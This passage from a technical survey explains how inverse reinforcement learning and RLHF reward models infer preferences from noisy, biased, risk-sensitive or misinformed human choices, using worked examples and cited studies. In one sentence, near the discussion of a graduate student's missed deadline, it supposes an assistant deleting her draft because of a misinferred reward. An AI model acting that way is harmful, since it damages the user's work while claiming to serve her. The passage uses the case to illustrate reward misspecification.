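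The proof needs only one decision between two actions. Suppose the bridge is the better route, and a careful driver with an assigned β of 4 takes it 99% of the time. Careless drivers, with an assigned β of 0.5, always take the main road. Each driver's record counts once in the likelihood. Starting from a guess that the routes are equally good, the careful driver pulls the estimate towards the bridge with a force proportional to 4 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 3.92, and each careless driver pulls it towards the main road with a force proportional to 0.5. With seven careless drivers, the estimate still favours the bridge. With eight, it favours the main road, and with 17 it puts the main road ahead by 0.6, where the largest possible gap is 1.

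In this calculation, β is the weight of a demonstrator's vote. A lower β shrinks the vote but never reverses it, because any positive β implies that she chooses the better option more often than not. A large enough group making the same mistake will therefore always outvote the other demonstrators. Estimating the βs from the same records wouldn't help. With eight careless drivers, the likelihood strongly favours the explanation that the main road is better, the eight drivers are precise and the careful driver is choosing at random.

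Kim and colleagues propose replacing the noise model with constraints. The analyst sets an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with perfect behaviour, and keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. If the careful driver loses at most 0.01 and the others at most 1, the main road can be at most about 0.01 better than the bridge, however many drivers take the main road. But this gives a range of answers, from the main road being about 0.01 better to the bridge being 1 better. The method also requires someone to know the limits. When nobody does, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial.

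They tested both methods on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward (lower is better). As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this figure fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the constraint method but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for the likelihood method. When each new demonstrator instead knew more shortcuts than the last, and the twentieth knew them all, the constraint method reached 0.002 and the likelihood method only 0.330.

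Another experiment trained reward estimates for a small language model that answers arithmetic questions by calling calculator tools. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one of the five tools and made dummy calls for the others. The likelihood method ranked the correct response above a response with at most one error only 32% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The constraint method did so 70% of the time.

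These comparisons are weak evidence about the best possible likelihood method, because the one on the grid used β = 1 for everyone. Also, the demonstrators' errors came from ignorance, which a model of random slips doesn't describe at any β.

### Weighing an inferred reward against a cost

Recommending a route requires only the order of the options. Many decisions require the size of the gap between them as well. Suppose a resident takes the bridge on nine trips for every one on the main road, and the council is deciding whether to keep the bridge open. In the exponentiated-return model the gap in return is the logarithm of the odds divided by β:

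$$R_{\text{bridge}}-R_{\text{main}}=\frac{\log 9}{\beta}=\frac{2.20}{\beta}.$$

At β = 1 the bridge is worth 2.20 more to her than the main road, and at β = 4 it is worth 0.55 more. If her share of the upkeep comes to 1 in the same units, the bridge should stay open if β = 1 and close if β = 4. The decision changes at β = 2.20, and her record of trips doesn't show whether her β is above or below that value. Theorem 57 doesn't help, because a wrong β rescales the inferred reward but leaves the cost unchanged.

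The same thing happens whenever a designer adds an inferred reward to a hand-written one, such as a penalty for energy use or for entering a forbidden area. If the analyst assumed too low a β, the inferred reward is too large and may outweigh the penalty, and if he assumed too high a β, the penalty may outweigh what the person wants. So a low guess, which is cautious when there are few observations, can be reckless here because it exaggerates how strongly the person feels.

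### Adding up two people

Maria prefers the northern of two proposed bus routes by 1 unit of reward, and Paul prefers the southern route by 1, so a council that adds up their rewards should be indifferent. Maria's β is 4 and Paul's is 1. When each chooses between the two routes, Maria takes the northern one 98% of the time and Paul takes the southern one 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for both infers a reward gap of 4 for Maria and 1 for Paul, so the total favours the northern route by 3.

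With three more residents like Paul, the southern route should win by 4 to 1, but the inferred rewards make it a tie. Maria's preference counts four times because she chooses consistently. People who are tired, distracted, new to the city or unused to the analyst's test will have smaller inferred rewards, so a sum over the population will give their interests less weight.

If the council counted each person's preferred route once and ignored how strongly they prefer it, it would treat someone who barely notices the difference the same as someone who can't get to work without the northern route. Rescaling everybody's rewards to the same range would work for Maria and Paul, but only because they care equally.

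### Caring little or finding it hard

Fixing β rules out in advance the possibility that Paul has a strong preference but often chooses badly, so the analyst treats every inconsistent choice as one that matters little to Paul.

A wrongly set temperature is most misleading where people find important choices hard. Say someone picks coffee over tea 95% of the time, but picks the better of two pension plans only 60% of the time because the documents are confusing. At β = 1, the inferred reward gap is 2.94 for the drinks and 0.41 for the pensions, so the choice of drink seems seven times as important. If her β for pension plans were 0.05, the pension gap would be about 8. An assistant that relied on the β = 1 estimates would put its effort into her choice of drink instead of her pension.

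An analyst can look for signs of difficulty outside the choice itself. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that adjusts β using signals such as clicks and the time a person spends on a question, or using a model's prediction of how hard the question is. Such signals are indirect, since a long delay may mean that the choice is hard, that it matters, or that the person was interrupted.

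### Letting β vary

If one β for everything is wrong, the obvious remedy is to let it vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant by a function β(s) of the state, so that a trajectory's weight becomes

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{s}\beta(s)\,R(s)\Big),$$

with the sum running over the states along the trajectory. Lerner points out that with only one person the two functions are redundant. The analyst then doesn't know the relative sizes of rewards in different states, in addition to not knowing the overall scale. Even if he knew every product exactly, the positive β(s) could stretch or shrink each reward separately, and only its sign would be certain.

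Lerner's solution is to observe several people who want the same thing but differ in where they are competent. In one preliminary simulation on a small grid, the method recovered parameters he had built into the artificial agents. He planned tests with human data from a cooking game but didn't carry them out, so there is no evidence yet that the method works on people. The assumption of a shared goal is plausible when an experimenter assigns the goal, but much less so when people pursue their own.

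Other researchers have varied β by the person's expertise or the kind of feedback. Horter and colleagues instead vary it from one judgement to the next, using an outside opinion about which judgements to trust. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model assumes that a person prefers answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

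$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(r_1-r_2)\big)},$$

usually with β = 1. This is the exponentiated-return model with two options.

People's judgements are subject to well-known biases. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, most people think that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues ask another language model, the judge, to estimate the probability $D_f$ that a person's preference reflects such a bias. They then set

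$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta-D_f)\big)}.$$

The threshold θ is the value of $D_f$ at which β is one half, and $k$ controls how steeply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets they used θ = 0.4 and $k$ = 30. A judgement with $D_f$ = 0.3 gets β = 0.95 and one with $D_f$ = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch that turns off suspicious judgements. The estimate depends on the person's answer as well as the question, so a person with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β.

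### Three biased labels for every correct one

The smaller dataset, BRU, contains 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, with 21 in the test set. The larger, CogBias, has about 30,000 cases. Horter and colleagues used 29 of its 30 bias types and left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias. They turned each case into a pair with one correct (or least biased) answer and one biased answer. They simulated the human judgements, with three labels preferring the biased answer for every one preferring the correct answer. They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to fine-tune a language model with seven billion parameters, and measured how often it answered new questions correctly.

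| Biased to correct labels (CogBias) | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Other fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and random values did about as badly as β = 1. On BRU, varying β gave 49.2% correct answers and the fixed values about 9% to 10%. Varying β beat the untrained model by 8.3 points there, which isn't statistically significant with 21 questions. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias after training. Performance on a general test of truthfulness didn't change significantly.

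In the example with the careful and careless drivers, every fixed β fails because of the voting rule. Three labels against one favour the biased answer by 1.10/β, which is positive for every positive β. When β varies, the correct answer wins if the β of its labels is more than three times that of the biased ones. Here the values are 0.95 and 0.05, so the correct answer wins.

Success therefore depends on the judge. On BRU, where Horter and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, the judge gave the biased answer the higher bias score in 98% of pairs. On CogBias they used a much smaller model, which did so in 82%. All 21 CogBias bias types where the judge was more than 85% accurate improved by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1, while the four types where it was less than 55% accurate improved by one point or less. When they gave the judge information only about the question, not the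 person's chosen answer, accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%, about the same as with no adjustment.

The method also had help that the fixed values lacked. Horter and colleagues chose θ and $k$ for CogBias by checking which settings best separated correct from biased answers on a validation set, and they corrected the small judge with 20 annotated examples for each type of bias. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with real annotators, whose mistakes may not follow a fixed ratio. Both datasets also have answers that are right or least biased by design. Where people disagree about values, using a judge to give some preferences less weight means choosing whose preferences count. Horter and colleagues mention this risk of paternalism and defend the method on the ground that they apply it only to biases that psychologists have documented.

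### Correcting a bias or discounting it

A lower β gives a biased judgement less weight, but it doesn't recover what the person would have said without the bias. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, the correct answer wins because some labels were correct and the judge could find them. If all the labels had been biased, every positive β would still favour the biased answer, and a β of zero would leave the analyst with no evidence.

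Discounting also loses the size of the preference. With three biased labels to one correct, and β at 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for the biased ones, the best-fitting reward puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6. If the judge is more certain about the same labels, with $D_f$ at 0.2 for the correct ones and 0.6 for the biased ones, the gap becomes 5.6. Any comparison of this reward with a cost therefore depends on the judge's confidence and the choice of $k$.

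To correct a bias, the analyst has to model it. Suppose he knows that a confident tone adds 2 to the appeal of the biased answer at β = 1. If people choose that answer three to one, its total lead is 1.10, so the correct answer would lead by 0.90 without the tone. The biased labels then provide evidence about what people think of the content, even if nobody can tell which individual labels are biased. But the analyst has to get the number 2 from somewhere other than the labels. Ghosal and colleagues' oracle had this kind of information about its simulated people, and the extra reward it earned over the fitted β shows how much the robot lost by treating a bias as noise.

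## How does exponentiating return change the treatment of chance?

The main road flows freely half the time (−1) and jams half the time (−3). Its average return is −2, so an MCE driver with β = 1 takes it on 26% of her trips, as before. Under the exponentiated-return model, she takes it on 35%. Her tastes and precision are the same in both models, so the extra nine points come from how the exponentiated-return model treats the uncertainty in traffic.

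### Conditioning on optimality also changes the odds

In Levine's derivation, $Q(s,a)$ is the logarithm of the probability that every step from now on is optimal. When an action has an uncertain outcome, that probability is an average over the possible next states $s'$, each weighted by its chance:

$$\exp Q(s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)\big)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp V(s').$$

Taking logarithms gives the recursion

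$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big].$$

An MCE demonstrator instead uses $r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, which takes the ordinary average over next states. The log of the expected exponential is never smaller than this average, and the two are equal only when all the possible next states have the same value. Levine calls the recursion that uses the log of the expected exponential optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate it even if the likely outcomes are terrible.

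Bayes' rule shows where the optimism comes from. Given that every step was optimal, the chance of each next state becomes

$$p(s'\mid s,a,O=1)=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp V(s')}{\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\exp V(s')]}.$$

So the chance of a free run on the main road rises from 50% to 88%. (The simulated optimism bias in the previous section multiplied the true odds by the same kind of factor.) This is correct as a statement about probability. If we picked out the days on which every step was optimal, the main road would have flowed freely on most of them, since a jam makes a day unlikely to qualify. But it is a mistake to assume that the driver chooses every day as she does on those days, because she can't know in the morning which kind of day it will be.

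Levine also describes the model as one in which the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, and pays for departing from the true odds. The mathematics behind this is an identity:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\exp V\big]=\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[V]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $q$ is any other distribution. The modelled demonstrator chooses her own luck $q$ and pays the KL divergence from the real odds.

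### One gamble at several reward scales

A gamble with equal chances of +2 and −4 has a mean of −1. (Because one reward is positive, the exponentiated returns are weights rather than probabilities, which makes no difference here.) With β written out, the exponentiated-return model values the gamble at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(\tfrac12 e^{2\beta}+\tfrac12 e^{-4\beta}\big)$.

| β | Value in the exponentiated-return model | Modelled chance of winning | Value in the MCE model |
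|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.96 | 51.5% | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.56 | 65% | −1 |
| 1 | +1.31 | 99.75% | −1 |
| 10 | +1.93 | almost 100% | −1 |

At β = 1, the modelled demonstrator turns a fair coin into one that almost always wins, with a penalty of 0.68. Her average return under the new odds is 1.99, so the value after subtracting the penalty is 1.31. For small β, the value is close to the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, which here is −1 + 4.5β.

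Reward scale therefore sets the demonstrator's attitude to risk as well as the amount of noise in her choices. When β is near zero she is neutral about risk but chooses almost at random, and as β grows she chooses more precisely but values each action nearer to its best possible outcome. No value of β describes someone who reliably maximises her average return, which most people would call rational.

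The size of the loss hardly matters either. At β = 1 the gamble is worth 1.31 whether the loss is 4 or 4 million, because its value can't fall more than (log 2)/β below the win. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can reach a goal by a safe two-step path or try a one-step shortcut, which is equally likely to lead to the goal, worth 1, or to a disaster, worth −100. If each reward comes once, on arrival, and a reward at the first step isn't discounted, the shortcut's average return is −49.5. The modelled agent still prefers the shortcut whenever the discount factor is below 1 − log 2 = 0.31. Multiplying both rewards by ten makes the agent more willing to gamble, and it then prefers the shortcut at any discount factor below 0.93.

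### What the analyst concludes

If someone picks the gamble and a sure thing equally often, an analyst who knows what winning and losing are worth to her can infer what the sure thing is worth to her. At β = 1, the analyst would infer a value of +1.31 under the exponentiated-return model and −1 under the MCE model. If she in fact judges gambles by their average, the analyst using the exponentiated-return model will overestimate how much she values the sure thing.

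Suppose instead that the analyst knows the sure thing is worth −1 and the win +2, and wants to infer the value of the loss. MCE gives −4 at every β. The exponentiated-return model gives −5.3 at β = 0.1 and −9.6 at β = 0.2. Above β = 0.23 no value fits, because the half chance of winning makes the gamble worth more than −1 in the model, however bad the loss is.

A different error appears if the analyst fits the model to whole trajectories, including the chance events. At β = 1, the model predicts that a driver on the main road meets a jam on only 12% of trips, because jams have low returns. In fact, the road is jammed half the time, whatever she wants. To fit her trips, the analyst has to make jams and free runs equally rewarding, and he wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind jams. If she happened to meet a jam on 15 of 20 trips, the best fit would give a jam a reward log 3, or 1.10, higher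 than a free run, and the analyst would mistake her bad luck for a preference.

The MCE likelihood doesn't have this problem. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into terms for her actions, which depend on the reward, and terms for the transitions, which don't, so chance events don't affect the comparison between reward functions. Bad luck can still have some effect in practice, because the usual algorithm matches average features of the demonstrations, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood only if the observed transitions have the true frequencies. Gleave and Toyer consider this assumption reasonable for large data sets.

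### Holding chance fixed

Levine's repair is to forbid the demonstrator to change the odds. Among all distributions over trajectories, consider only those of the form

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

in which the start and the chance events follow their true probabilities and only the policy $\pi$ may vary. Then look for the member of this family that is closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution conditioned on optimality. This is an instance of variational inference, which replaces a distribution by the nearest one in a more convenient family. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, and what remains to be maximised is

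$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

expected reward plus the entropy of the actions. This is the MCE objective at β = 1, and its recursion contains the ordinary average of $V(s')$.

Ziebart reached the same policy by starting from maximum entropy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains that he needed a new principle because any achievable distribution over paths is a policy multiplied by the true dynamics, and the path distribution with the highest entropy may not have that form. According to *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the 2008 model is the distribution closest to the true dynamics among those that match the demonstrator's average features. The model still changes the dynamics where matching those features requires it.

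Besides fixing the dynamics, one also has to choose which entropy to reward. If the demonstrator gets a bonus for the entropy of the whole trajectory, she gains log 2 from the coin's randomness, and at β = 1 she values the gamble at −0.31 instead of −1. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits causal entropy with removing this bonus, which would otherwise attract policies to very random parts of the environment.

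### What the repair costs

The repaired $V$ is now only a lower bound on the log probability that all steps are optimal. For someone whose only option is the gamble, at β = 1, the log of the total weight is 1.31 and the bound is −1. The gap of 2.31 is the KL divergence from a fair coin to the 99.75% coin, and it is zero only when all possible outcomes are worth the same.

The meaning of the policy changes too. When the choice is between the gamble and a sure 0 at β = 1, conditioning on optimality gives the gamble a probability of 79%, while the repaired model gives it 27%. The 79% is a conditional probability in a world selected for good outcomes. The 27% comes from the policy closest to the conditional distribution among those a person could carry out, so it can't be obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the optimality variable. Levine finds this departure from the original framework a bit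 unsatisfying. An analyst who wants to model a person loses little by it, because the literal reading of the optimality variable had little behavioural content anyway.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, describe the repair as assuming that the agent believes it can affect the dynamics only by acting. Their objective contains a term for how far the expected states diverge from those the dynamics predict, and this assumption sets the term to zero.

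An older argument for treating actions and chance differently comes from Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. They start from an agent's behaviour, described as a probability distribution, and ask what utility function could lie behind it. They require utilities to be real numbers, to add up across events (apart from a constant), and to be higher for more probable events. These requirements force utility to be a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability, plus a constant. An agent that starts from a default distribution $P_0$ and pursues a new target utility $U$, while paying for every departure from the default, ends up with

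$$P(x)\propto P_0(x)\,\exp\big(U(x)/\alpha\big),$$

where α is the temperature. They interpret the payment as the resource cost of decision-making.

This formula turned the fair coin into a 99.75% coin. It makes sense for an agent's choices, since a person can make an effort to depart from her habits, but effort cannot change a coin's odds. Ortega and Braun accordingly distinguish two roles for probability in a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings. The probabilities of its outputs are propensities, which govern what it does, and the probabilities of its inputs are plausibilities, which express what it expects to observe. Treating an outcome as more probable because it is more desirable is reasonable for a propensity, but for a plausibility it amounts to wishful thinking.

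### Does scale still matter after the repair?

In the MCE model, β affects how noisy choices are but not the value of a simple gamble. The gamble is worth −1 at every β if no choices follow it. If winning leads to a further choice, the gamble's value depends on β, because the soft value of that later state includes a bonus for having several options. An analyst who looked only at the first choice could mistake this preference for options for a preference for risk.

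The repair also requires the analyst to assume that the demonstrator is exactly risk-neutral, and many people aren't. Suppose a demonstrator is indifferent between the gamble and a sure −1.44. An MCE analyst who knows that the win is worth +2 will infer that the loss is worth −4.88. That may be right, but the demonstrator may instead value the loss at −4 and dislike gambling.

### Risk as a separate parameter

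Control engineers have long represented this dislike using risk-sensitive control, in which the agent maximises the expected value of an exponential of its return (or minimises that of its cost). The sign and size of the number in the exponent determine whether the agent seeks or avoids risk, and how strongly. The exponentiated-return model is a special case in which the agent has utility exp(βx) for a return of x. This curve bends upwards, so a gain raises utility by more than an equal loss lowers it. The +1.31 in the table is the sure amount that has the same expected utility as the gamble.

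Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, put the different models on one scale. They repeat Levine's repair with the true dynamics held fixed, but measure closeness with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of which KL divergence is one member. The result is a softmax policy with a risk parameter η. In terms of rewards, at β = 1, its recursion is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(-\eta V(s'))\big].$$

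| η | Attitude | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| close to −1 | the demonstrator conditioned on optimality | +1.31 |
| −0.1 | mildly risk-seeking | −0.56 |
| close to 0 | the MCE demonstrator | −1 |
| 0.1 | mildly risk-averse | −1.44 |
| 1 | strongly risk-averse | −3.31 |

They prove that the policy conditioned on optimality is the limit as η falls to −1, and that the MCE policy is the risk-neutral limit. The amount of noise is the same in every row of the table. A person can therefore be precise and cautious, or sloppy and risk-seeking, which a single β can't express. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) proves the corresponding result in continuous time, for both signs of the risk parameter.

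Ito and Kashima show that when the dynamics are deterministic, every η gives the same policy. The demonstrator's own random choices still make her returns uncertain, but the model doesn't treat that uncertainty as risk. An analyst who has watched the driver only on routes with fixed returns has therefore learned nothing about η.

### Inferring risk attitude from behaviour

We can separate η from the rewards by observing a demonstrator's choices between sure outcomes and her choices involving gambles over the same outcomes. Her choices among a sure win, a sure loss and some sure amounts in between determine the gaps in βR. The sure amount that she picks as often as a gamble between the win and the loss then determines η. The overall reward scale remains unknown because η measures her risk attitude relative to her temperature. These choices also test the exponentiated-return model, which fixes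 η at −1. Under that model, someone who chooses a sure +2 over a sure +1.31 only twice as often as the reverse should find a coin toss for +2 or −4 as attractive as the sure +1.31. It seems unlikely that a person would have both preferences.

If the analyst sees only gambles, a strong dislike of the loss and a dislike of risk can look alike, so he needs further assumptions to tell them apart. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) infers a cost function and a risk attitude together. It represents the attitude by a coherent risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number from the average cost to the worst case. Participants' driving styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral, and the method predicted their behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially where a collision was possible. These results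 are weaker evidence than they seem against a model in which everyone seeks risk, because coherent risk measures of this kind can't represent a risk-seeker. One advantage of these measures over exponential utility is that doubling every cost doubles the value of every gamble, so the unit of cost doesn't affect the inferred attitude.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this earlier work uses a simpler model of the environment, in which the same chance events affect all the available actions. In their model, the demonstrator maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(R(\tau))]$, where the reward describes the task and $U$, an increasing function of the total return $R(\tau)$, describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The demonstrator is risk-neutral if $U$ is linear, risk-averse if it is concave, and risk-seeking if it is convex.

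With a general utility function $U$, the best action can depend on what the person has already earned. In their example, someone chooses between a safe 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the safe money after earning nothing so far, but to gamble after earning 1,000 euros. An exponential utility can't produce this pattern. If $w$ is past earnings and $x$ is the new payoff, then exp(β(w + x)) = exp(βw) exp(βx), so past earnings scale the utility of every option by the same factor. MCE and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators also ignore past earnings.

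Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small five-step problem with monetary rewards, given different amounts already earned. Ten gave answers that depended on that amount, which is suggestive evidence against all three standard models. But the participants described their choices instead of playing for money, and careless answers could also look like a dependence on past earnings.

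Their theory shows how much data the separation needs, even when the reward is given and only $U$ has to be learned. One environment isn't enough, because two utility functions can both explain a person's behaviour perfectly there and yet have no optimal policy in common once the odds or the rewards change. If the analyst saw all her optimal policies for every possible set of odds and rewards, he could identify $U$ uniquely, but no experiment can supply that much data. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) needs less because it assumes that the person's risk aversion is one of a finite list of candidates. The analyst then only needs, for any two candidates, an environment in which they lead to different best actions, and he can design his questions accordingly.

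Lazzati and Metelli's demonstrator also makes no mistakes, so there is no β to estimate. They leave open the problem of learning the reward and the utility function together. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines a softmax with psychologically motivated value functions and recovers the parameters of its agents' risk preferences, on a grid world and on a ride-sharing problem built from real data. Because the agents followed the behavioural models the method was designed for, the results show that the fitting works, but not that people behave this way.

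All these methods also assume that the demonstrator knows the odds. Someone who turns down the coin toss may be cautious, hate losing, or think the coin is biased against her.

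## What is inferred when mistakes come from false beliefs?

A driver who thinks a fair coin is biased against her makes a different kind of mistake from one whose hand slips. The MCE and Boltzmann-rational models allow only for slips. In these models, the demonstrator knows where she is, the probability of each outcome of each action, and how much she would like each outcome. She evaluates her options correctly, and her errors are action noise, meaning random deviations in the action she takes.

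Under action noise, each choice is drawn independently, so a mistake today doesn't make the same mistake more likely tomorrow. Mistakes also become rarer as they lose more reward. At β = 1, a driver choosing between two routes takes the worse one 27% of the time if its reward is lower by 1, and 1.8% of the time if it is lower by 4. When the difference is 1, the chance that she takes the worse route ten days in a row is about two in a million.

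Errors from false beliefs need not follow this pattern. Someone who has misread a pension brochure will choose the wrong plan every year until somebody corrects her. She can also become more likely to make the mistake as the stakes rise. Suppose she mistakes each of two plans for the other, so she believes the worse one is better by the same amount. At β = 1, she picks the worse plan 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 99.97% of the time if the gap is 8.

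### The bridge that wasn't closed

Suppose an out-of-date sign convinces the driver that the bridge is closed. She expects a return of −10 from going there, because she would have to turn round at the barrier. The bridge is open, and crossing it would still give her a return of −1. Her β is 1 and she knows the other two routes well.

| | Bridge | Main road | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her trips while she believes the sign | 0.03% | 88% | 12% |
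| Her trips once she knows the truth | 70.5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| Prediction from the reward inferred under action noise | 0.03% | 88% | 12% |

The analyst knows that the bridge is open and assumes that she knows it too. If he also knows the returns of the other two routes, he can work out the bridge's return from the odds. She takes the main road $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as often as the bridge, so he infers a return of −10. With a real record of 250 trips, she would probably never cross the bridge, and he could only rule out returns above −6.3 with 95% confidence.

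The analyst's inferred reward predicts the driver's trips perfectly while she is misinformed, but it fails once she learns the truth. She then takes the bridge on most days, while the inferred reward still predicts one crossing in 3,400 trips. If the analyst instead uses the true returns and fits only β, he gets 0.06, which describes a driver who picks her routes almost at random.

The figure of −10 is her value for driving to a barrier and turning back, but the analyst has assigned it to an open bridge. If he knew about the sign, he would see that her trips carry almost no information about the open bridge, and he would keep his earlier opinion of it.

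A false belief can also make someone seem to value a place. If the bridge is closed but she thinks it is open, she will drive up to it, turn round and take the main road home. An analyst who assumes she knew about the closure has to infer that she finds the detour itself rewarding, whereas one who knows about her mistake has good evidence that she prefers the bridge to the main road.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But if the analyst treats her mistake as noise in her actions, her behaviour fits equally well with having overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also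 mislead the analyst. If he explains her behaviour by a strong preference for immediate rewards, he may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### Small errors about the odds

A driver can also be wrong about a probability. Suppose the bridge's only drawback is the risk of a crash, which she values at −10,000. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000, the average return is −1. If she believes it is 1 in 1,000, she expects −10 and behaves exactly like the driver who thinks the bridge is closed. An analyst who knows the true chance and assumes that she does too will infer that she values a crash at −100,000. Her choices depend on the believed probability multiplied by the payoff, so the analyst can't tell from them which of the two is unusual. Choices don't separate β from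 the size of the reward either, but a false belief about the crash risk changes the order of the routes as well as their scale.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general result of this kind. In their Theorem 5, the demonstrator acts on one set of transition probabilities and the analyst's model contains another. They again measure the distance between the true and the inferred reward from 0 to 1, with 0 for rewards that rank all policies in the same order. However small the difference between the two sets of probabilities, the analyst cannot guarantee any bound on this distance below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards have almost nothing in common. The theorem applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators. A wrong β is still harmless by this measure.

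The proof relies on redistribution over next states, with large rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose a free run on the main road is worth +98 and a jam −102, so that the average at even odds is −2. If the driver believes that the chance of a jam is 51%, she expects −4, and the main road looks as bad to her as the ring road. With more ordinary rewards of −1 and −3, the same error of one percentage point moves her estimate only from −2 to −2.02. An analyst can therefore limit the effect of false beliefs by ruling out extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate mention this remedy, but point out that the true reward has to be among those the analyst keeps. That is a safe assumption for a commute, but less safe for decisions about surgery, insurance or crashes, where large payoffs with small probabilities matter most.

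### Learning what the demonstrator believes

To avoid these errors, the analyst can include the demonstrator's beliefs in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who may be wrong about the world and may also abandon their own plans. One character, Alice, discounts the future hyperbolically, so a reward becomes disproportionately tempting when it is near. When she plans her walk, she doesn't predict that she will want to stop at a doughnut shop once she is close to it. This naivety is a false belief about her own future choices. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and plans for it. An analyst who ignores Alice's false belief could mistake her stop at the shop for her considered preference, and the difference between the two women's walks for a difference in taste.

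Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate beliefs about how actions work. They assume an MCE demonstrator with a discount factor γ and replace the true transition probabilities in her soft values by her own:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

Here $T_\phi$ stands for what the demonstrator believes each action does. The analyst knows the reward $R_i$ in each training task $i$ and searches for the beliefs $T_\phi$, shared by all tasks, that make her observed actions most likely. He then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers her reward in a new task by ordinary IRL.

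One training task isn't enough to identify a user's beliefs about what the buttons do. If she is trying to reach a single target, the belief that every button leads straight to it explains whatever she pressed. With many targets, one set of beliefs has to explain all her attempts. As a second safeguard, Reddy and colleagues also try allowing only beliefs under which each button has an effect that one of the buttons really has.

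They first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with simulated users who were wrong about what their buttons did. One user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, and another mixed them up differently in different places. The method recovered the beliefs of both, though the uniform mix-up was much easier to recover. For the user with the uniform mix-up, ordinary MCE inference, which assumes that she knows what her buttons do, failed to learn what she wanted. It succeeded once it used the method's estimate of her beliefs. In another simulation, the user believed that the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration. The method correctly found that she was ignoring inertia.

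Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each participant played 45 rounds alone and 45 with an assistant, in varying order. To build the assistant, they looked for the version of the game's physics under which people's unaided play would have made the most sense, and found a slower game with weaker forces. When a player pressed a button, the assistant worked out what would have happened in the slower game and chose the action that came closest to producing that result in the real one. With its help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

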